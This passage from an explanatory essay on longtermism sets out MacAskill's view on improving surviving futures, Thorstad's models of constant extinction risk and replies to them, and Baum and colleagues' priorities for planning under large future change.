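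The ratio depends heavily on the estimates. If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures average 80% of the best, removing the risk gains as much as raising that average to 100%. If surviving futures average 90%, removing the risk gains more than twice as much. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think a high average is unlikely, because few possible futures come close to the best and even a society that seemed wonderful to us could fall short. This is hard to check without knowing what the best futures are like, and MacAskill says we should assume that we have almost no idea.

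He also says it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve futures in which humanity survives, so he claims only that this work is about as important as preventing catastrophe. But if his estimates are even roughly right, two transformations could differ more in value than survival and extinction do. We could then expect technology to transform human life and still know very little about how good the future will be.

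### Thorstad's objections

Large estimates of the value lost in extinction assume that humanity would otherwise last a very long time. In the paper behind his blog post, also called *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this assumption conflicts with the belief that existential risk is high. Suppose each century of human life has value *v* and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is

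v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four times as much as a single century if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%. In either case, eliminating all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, adds the value of one century.

Thorstad's model could reverse Parfit's ranking. Suppose the 99% war causes a collapse that lasts ten centuries, which add no value, and the risk of extinction per century stays the same as before the war. If that risk is 20%, survivors have only an 11% chance of lasting until recovery. The difference in value between peace and the 99% war is then about eight times the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war. The two differences are equal at a risk of about 6.7% a century, and below that Parfit's ranking holds. This result depends on the risk staying the same, but people without advanced technology might be less able to destroy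 themselves.

Thorstad argues that high risk weakens the case for reducing it unless the risk will soon fall, even if future centuries are more valuable than this one. If the value of each century rises with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 4.5 times the present century when the risk is 20%, and five million times when it is 0.02%. If a 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the 20% risk lasts for 50 centuries before dropping, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon, because future technology may be even more destructive.

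*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) criticises particular estimates, including one in Bostrom's later paper. That paper values a reduction in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives, because at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years. But even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires an average risk below about two in a million per century. A change that sounds tiny may therefore require enormous reductions in risk in future centuries, which nobody alive today can control.

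Thorstad also objects that reducing one danger does less good if others remain. At ten billion lives a century and a constant 20% risk of extinction each century, the expected number of future lives is about 40 billion, compared with 5 × 10¹⁶ if humanity is certain to last 500 million years. Population decline could also lower the expected number. Thorstad cites projections in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion people are ever born after today. He reports a related argument that wars and famines far short of extinction might reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. If so, a collapse and extinction would be closer in importance than Parfit thought.

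*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that even a constant risk could be much lower than Thorstad assumes. It also quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of lasting a billion years.

Uncertainty about the risk makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk will always be 20% a century and a 10% chance that it will always be 0.01%. The expected value of the future is then about 1,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that the risk is low. A collapse lasting ten centuries would reduce this by about four centuries, while extinction would reduce it to zero. Parfit's ranking therefore holds even for someone who thinks Thorstad's pessimistic case is probably right, provided they add up value over time and give some weight to a long, safe future. Thorstad's arguments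 are still an objection to treating such a future as the default.

### What should people do?

Baum and colleagues list five priorities that someone might adopt after thinking about the long-term future. They use a utilitarian view that counts all welfare equally, whenever it occurs, but only as an illustration, and some of them reject it.

| Priority | When it could be right |
|---|---|
| Reduce the risk of extinction | Humanity faces threats of extinction, and nothing else could change its long-term trajectory |
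| Reduce the risk of catastrophes that would permanently end advanced civilisation | Humanity faces such risks, and they would make the long-term trajectory worse |
| Speed up technological breakthroughs and make sure they improve welfare | Breakthroughs can come before a catastrophe |
| Speed up space settlement and make sure it improves welfare | Settlement can come before both a catastrophe and a technological breakthrough |
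| Improve welfare in the near term | Present actions don't affect the long-term trajectory, or nobody understands their effects well enough |

Someone who accepts that large change will come either way could adopt any of the five. Suppose the future holds either extinction or a transformation worth *V*. One policy cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which adds 0.01*V*. Another makes the transformation 2% better if it happens. The second policy adds 0.018*V* if the chance of extinction is 10%, which makes it the better choice, but only 0.008*V* if the chance is 60%, which makes it the worse one. The better policy therefore depends on the chance of extinction, even though large change is certain in both cases.

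Expecting large change can still help planners, because many forecasts assume that present trends will continue. Baum and colleagues mention a United Nations projection that gives a 95% chance of a world population between about 9.5 and 13.5 billion in 2100, and they say its trajectories could all count as the status quo. Such a range is useful for planning schools or pensions, but it would be a mistake to extend the same trends for a thousand years or to treat the range as covering every possible future.

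This warning matters more the longer a plan has to last. If the chance of a large break from present conditions were 0.5% a year, a 30-year plan would have an 86% chance of finishing before one occurred, and a 500-year plan about an 8% chance. A city building a bridge can mostly ignore the possibility, but a foundation meant to last forever, or a constitution that later generations can't amend, should not depend on present institutions, technology or population staying roughly as they are.

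Societies can allow for large change by avoiding commitments that people can't reverse. MacAskill favours aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state of society in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people can still choose among many futures. Lawmakers could give long-term rules an expiry date, so that later generations have to renew or replace them. But temporary rules give less protection against a future government that wants to remove them, so planners have to judge whether a rule is more likely to preserve a mistake or prevent one.
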